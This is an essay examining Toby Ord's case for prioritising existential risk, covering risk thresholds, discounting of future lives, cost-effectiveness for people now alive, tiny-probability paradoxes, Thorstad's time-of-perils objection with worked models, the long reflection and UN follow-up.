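Suppose an official has to allow or forbid an experiment that might destroy the world. She would forbid it if the chance of disaster were one in two, and might well allow it if the chance were one in a trillion. Whatever she decides, she is treating the risk as above or below the highest level she would accept, even if she refuses to say what that level is.

A follower of Deutsch could answer that she should choose by looking for the best explanation of what will happen and trying hard to find mistakes in it. The physicists who worried about setting fire to the atmosphere did roughly this when they worked out that the reaction would lose energy faster than it produced it, rather than comparing credences.

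The trouble is that explanations can be wrong, as the designers' was about the lithium in the 1954 hydrogen bomb. Somebody has to decide how far to rely on a calculation before acting on it. Ord worked on this problem with Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). If *X* is the disaster and *A* is the claim that the safety argument is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

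Suppose someone argues that the risk is one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk is really one in 1,000. The total risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the original estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

Deutsch could object that the one in 1,000 is another invented number. But the official still has to decide how many checks are enough, and she can't do that without some view of how likely a mistake is. With advanced AI she is in a worse position than the physicists were, because nobody has a calculation showing that people will keep control of it. If she refuses to estimate the risk and lets the work go ahead, she is relying on an argument for its safety that nobody has yet made.

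## What to do about a risk of this size

An official who accepts Ord's one-in-six estimate still has to decide what to give up to reduce the risk. Money for AI safety could have bought mosquito nets, and Ord, who worked on global poverty early in his career, knows how much good those nets do. He still thinks protecting humanity's long-term potential is one of the most important things anyone can work on, because the stakes are so high and so few people are doing it.

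### The stakes and the neglect

About a hundred billion people have lived so far. If humanity lasted a million years, like a typical mammal species, and births continued at their present rate, about a hundred trillion more would follow. Ord thinks their lives matter as much as ours.

Economists usually give less weight to benefits that come later. Ord accepts this for money, because people will probably be richer in future, so an extra pound will matter less to them, but he rejects it for lives. Someone who discounted lives by 1 per cent a year would have to believe that one death 2,000 years ago was worse than 400 million deaths today. Tyler Cowen, Walker's guest in November 2020, also refuses to discount future people's wellbeing in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), but he uses the point mainly to argue for faster economic growth.

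These arguments won't persuade a reader who thinks that people who are never born have lost nothing, so Ord tries to make a case that doesn't depend on that question. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters*, he defends the same priority under moral theories based on consequences, rules of conduct, cooperation and virtue. One reason he gives in the book is that everyone alive has inherited language, farming and medicine from people they can't repay, and the natural way to honour that debt is to pass the inheritance on. He also compares humanity, as a species 200,000 years into a life of a million years, to a person of about sixteen. We would call a sixteen-year-old reckless if she took a one-in-six chance of dying without much thought. Another reason is that, if there is no other intelligent life, humans may be the only part of the universe that can understand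 the rest.

These reasons don't all justify the same amount of effort. A debt to our ancestors may oblige us to look after what they built, but it doesn't determine how much we should spend, and most people would put an emergency today ahead of it. The claim that existential risk should come before almost everything else depends much more on the number of future people.

Ord illustrates the neglect with the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons. When he was writing, it had four staff and a budget of $1.4 million a year, less than an average McDonald's restaurant costs to run. The comparison is better evidence of the treaty's weakness than of low world spending on biosecurity, since the United States alone spends billions of dollars a year on biodefence. Ord also notes that people spend more on ice cream, about $60 billion in 2018, than on making sure that their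 own technologies don't destroy them. He counts only work aimed at preventing existential catastrophe, which excludes most spending on clean energy, for example.

Part of Ord's explanation is that safety is a public good. If a country with 1 per cent of the world's people pays to reduce the risk, it gets only about 1 per cent of the benefit to people now alive. Most of the other beneficiaries aren't born yet and can't pay or vote.

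### Counting only people now alive

Reducing the risk could be worth a great deal even if future people counted for nothing. Suppose a programme cuts a one-in-ten risk of everyone's death by a hundredth of itself, from 10 per cent to 9.9. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is

8,000,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 8,000,000.

If the programme cost $40 billion, it would spend $5,000 per life saved, roughly what the most effective health charities spend. If the risk were only 0.38 per cent, the superforecasters' figure for extinction from AI, the same proportional cut would save about 300,000 lives, and the programme would have to cost no more than about $1.5 billion to be as cost-effective.

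Governments routinely pay much more than $5,000 to save a life. The United States values a life at more than $10 million when it decides whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Cutting the risk from 10 to 9.9 per cent would save about 340,000 Americans in expectation, worth over $3 trillion by that standard. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) that ordinary cost-benefit analysis of this kind would already justify spending far more than governments do now.

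But eight million is too high for Ord's AI estimate, because a machine takeover might leave people alive, and many of today's eight billion people will have died of other causes before a catastrophe in, say, 2090. A harder problem is that nobody knows what it costs to reduce the risk from 10 per cent to 9.9. Health researchers can compare malaria deaths in villages with and without nets, but AI safety researchers can't make a similar comparison.

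### Gambling on tiny probabilities

Critics often describe the case for reducing existential risk as a gamble in which an enormous prize makes up for hopeless odds. Some supporters have invited this description. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* quotes a passage in which Bostrom suggests that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk might be worth more than saving a billion lives. Philosophers compare this kind of reasoning to handing your wallet to an unarmed mugger because he promises you an astronomical reward tomorrow. However little you believe him, he can always promise enough to make the expected value of paying him positive.

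A one-in-six risk is far higher than the odds in Pascal's mugging. People insure their homes against fires that are much less likely, and they'd think a one-in-a-hundred chance of a plane crashing was a good reason not to fly. Governments don't need an unusual view about tiny probabilities to act on the risk, as long as humanity as a whole can change it noticeably.

The charge is stronger when applied to one person's contribution. Suppose 100,000 people spend their careers on the problem and together reduce the risk from 10 per cent to 9. On average, each person has lowered it by one in ten million. That is worth 800 lives in expectation, which would be an extraordinary career, but each person will almost certainly make no difference to whether the catastrophe happens. A voter in a large country has a similar chance of deciding an election, and most people don't think it foolish to vote.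 But a voter knows which party her vote helps. When the effect is as small as one in ten million, it's hard for a safety researcher to be sure that she is lowering the risk rather than raising it, because her work may make an AI system easier to sell and so speed up the race she is worried about.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021) that ignoring tiny probabilities altogether has its own problem. Imagine that someone is certain to get a good year of life. She can trade it for a very slightly smaller chance of a vastly better prize, then trade that for a slightly smaller chance of something vastly better again, and so on. Accepting every trade leaves her with almost no chance of winning anything, but stopping at any point means turning down an arbitrarily large prize to avoid a minute increase in risk. The only other way out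 is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C. Nobody has an answer that most philosophers find comfortable. A government with enough money to reduce the risk appreciably can use the calculation about people now alive without solving this puzzle, but a person deciding on her own career has a harder time avoiding it.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the counterintuitive argument in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) that the more danger humanity is in, the less important it often is to reduce it. He extends a model that Ord developed with Thomas Adamczewski.

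In the simplest version, the risk is the same in every century, *r*, each century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and a catastrophe ends everything. The chance of surviving *n* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, so the expected number of future centuries is

(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + … = (1 − *r*)/*r*.

When *r* is one in six, this comes to five centuries. Suppose somebody removes all of this century's risk but leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. Humanity is then certain to survive this century and can expect five more, for a total of six, which is a gain of one century.

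The answer is the same for any other *r*. If the risk were one in 600, humanity could expect 599 more centuries, and removing this century's risk would raise that to 600. A higher risk leaves more to remove but also shortens the expected future, and the two effects cancel exactly. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is therefore worth *fv*. A post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford philosophy blog, describes the value of one century as "Nothing to sneeze at, but hardly astronomical."

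Making the future more valuable strengthens the case for reducing the risk less than one might expect. Suppose each century is better than the last, with values of *v*, 2*v*, 3*v* and so on. Removing this century's risk is then worth *v*/*r*, where *r* is the risk. This is 6*v* if the risk is one in six, as Ord estimates, and 1,000*v* if it is one in a thousand. So someone who thinks the risk is low has a stronger reason to remove it than someone who agrees with Ord.

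The objection barely affects the calculation about people now alive, because a century of human life is still worth billions of lives. It could undermine the stronger claim that existential risk matters far more than anything else. According to the *Summary* of his argument, Thorstad concludes that work on existential risk may be valuable but is one of several competing global priorities.

The result also depends on how long a reduction lasts. If a treaty or a discovery halved the risk permanently, from one in six to one in twelve, humanity could expect eleven more centuries instead of five, a gain of six. Halving it for this century alone would gain only half a century. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report by Muñoz Morán, extends the same model and varies how long the reduction lasts, how risk changes over time, and how value grows.

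### What the reply has to assume

Ord expects the risk to fall sharply and permanently once humanity reaches existential security, a view philosophers call the time of perils hypothesis. If it is true, surviving this century is worth far more, because a very long future may follow.

How much more depends on when the danger ends and how low the risk then falls. The table shows the gain, in centuries, from removing this century's risk. It uses Thorstad's assumption that every century has equal value, and a risk of one in six per century for as long as the dangerous period lasts.

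| Length of the dangerous period, including this century | Later risk of 1 in 100 per century | Later risk of 1 in 10,000 per century |
|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 14 | 1,389 |
| 10 centuries | 4 | 324 |
| 50 centuries | 1.0 | 1.2 |

If the danger lasts for 50 centuries, humanity almost certainly won't survive to reach the safe period, and the gain is back to about one century. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* describes the hypothesis as requiring less than 50 centuries of elevated risk, followed by a risk below 1 per cent per century. With these numbers, the value is astronomical only if the dangerous period is much shorter than 50 centuries and the later risk is much lower than 1 per cent per century.

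The risk must also stay low. If every tenth century were as dangerous as this one, humanity could expect fewer than 60 more centuries, even with no risk in between. Perfect safety isn't necessary, though. If the risk started at one in six and halved every century, humanity would have about a 70 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely.

Thorstad examined three arguments that the risk will fall in this way and found none convincing. One is that people will settle other planets. That would protect humanity from an asteroid, but an engineered disease could travel with the settlers and a hostile AI system could follow them. Ord agrees that settling space helps only against disasters that would strike a single world.

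Ord hopes people will become wiser and build institutions that take these risks seriously. The prospect of eventual catastrophe is a good reason to want existential security, but it isn't evidence that humanity will achieve it. Technologies may keep getting more dangerous, and institutions can decay.

But someone can doubt the hypothesis and still take it seriously. If she gives a one-in-ten chance to the version with two dangerous centuries and a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century after that, and otherwise expects the risk to stay at one in six, removing this century's risk adds about 140 centuries to the future's expected length. If she gives that version only a one-in-10,000 chance, the gain falls to little more than one century. The argument that even this chance is enough, because the future might last vastly longer, again relies on tiny probabilities.

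In another paper, according to *Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad objects to calculations that assume a small cut in the total risk over humanity's whole future, because even that may require an enormous cut in every century's risk. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving a billion years (ten million centuries), humanity would need to keep the average risk below about two in a million per century, roughly 90,000 times lower than Ord's estimate for this century.

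### Security first, then reflection

Ord's plan for humanity has three stages. People should first reach existential security, then take time to work out what kind of future would be best, and only then create it. He thinks the first stage is urgent and the others can wait.

Most of Ord's advice to governments is specific. He wants the Biological Weapons Convention to have a budget of about $80 million, in line with the Chemical Weapons Convention's, and the power to investigate suspected breaches. He thinks companies that make custom DNA should screen every order for dangerous germs, and that the United States should stop keeping its land-based nuclear missiles ready to launch on a warning that might be false. His advice on AI is less specific, mainly because nobody knew in 2020 what an effective AI treaty would require. He recommends research on making advanced systems safe and international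 work on how to govern them.

More generally, Ord wants people to develop protective technologies faster than dangerous ones. He and Greenberg discussed this idea, known as differential technological development, on Clearer Thinking. For example, vaccines and better detection of new diseases could arrive before the tools that would make an attack easy. This approach doesn't require stopping science altogether, which Ord thinks would be impossible and a loss. But the two kinds of technology are hard to tell apart, because research on how a germ spreads can help both a vaccine designer and an attacker.

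Ord tells individuals to consider working on these risks, giving money to people who do, or talking about them. He discussed careers at some length with Wiblin and colleagues. He also warns readers not to exaggerate the risks, take irreversible actions alone, or spread dangerous information. If twenty laboratories each decide independently whether to publish a dangerous result, one overly optimistic laboratory is enough for it to be published.

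The second stage, which Ord calls the long reflection, might last for centuries. People would live ordinary and, he hopes, very good lives while they argued about questions such as what makes a life go well, how much animals and digital minds matter, and whether humans should change their own nature. They would put off only the choices that couldn't be undone. They would wait on those because past generations were confident about moral views that now look terrible, and our generation probably holds some views like that too.

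The economist Robin Hanson attacked the proposal in *'Long Reflection' Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021). He argued that preventing irreversible choices everywhere for centuries would require something like a strong world government, and its rulers might never decide that the reflection was over. This is a serious problem for Ord, since a government that nobody can remove is one of the catastrophes in his own definition. Ord would prefer restraint that most people supported to restraint by force, but even a small group that disagreed could ruin it by sending out a fleet of spacecraft or building an uncontrolled AI system.

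### What governments have taken up

Some of Ord's concerns have reached the United Nations. In *Our Common Agenda* (2021), Guterres proposed regular reports on major global risks and a special envoy to speak for future generations. Ord had recommended finding ways to represent future generations in democratic institutions. At a summit in September 2024, member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, which isn't legally binding. The following year the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI. The Biological Weapons Convention has changed much less, though its members agreed in 2022 to add one post to its staff.

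Guterres has also called repeatedly for international governance of AI. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade countries to agree on it.
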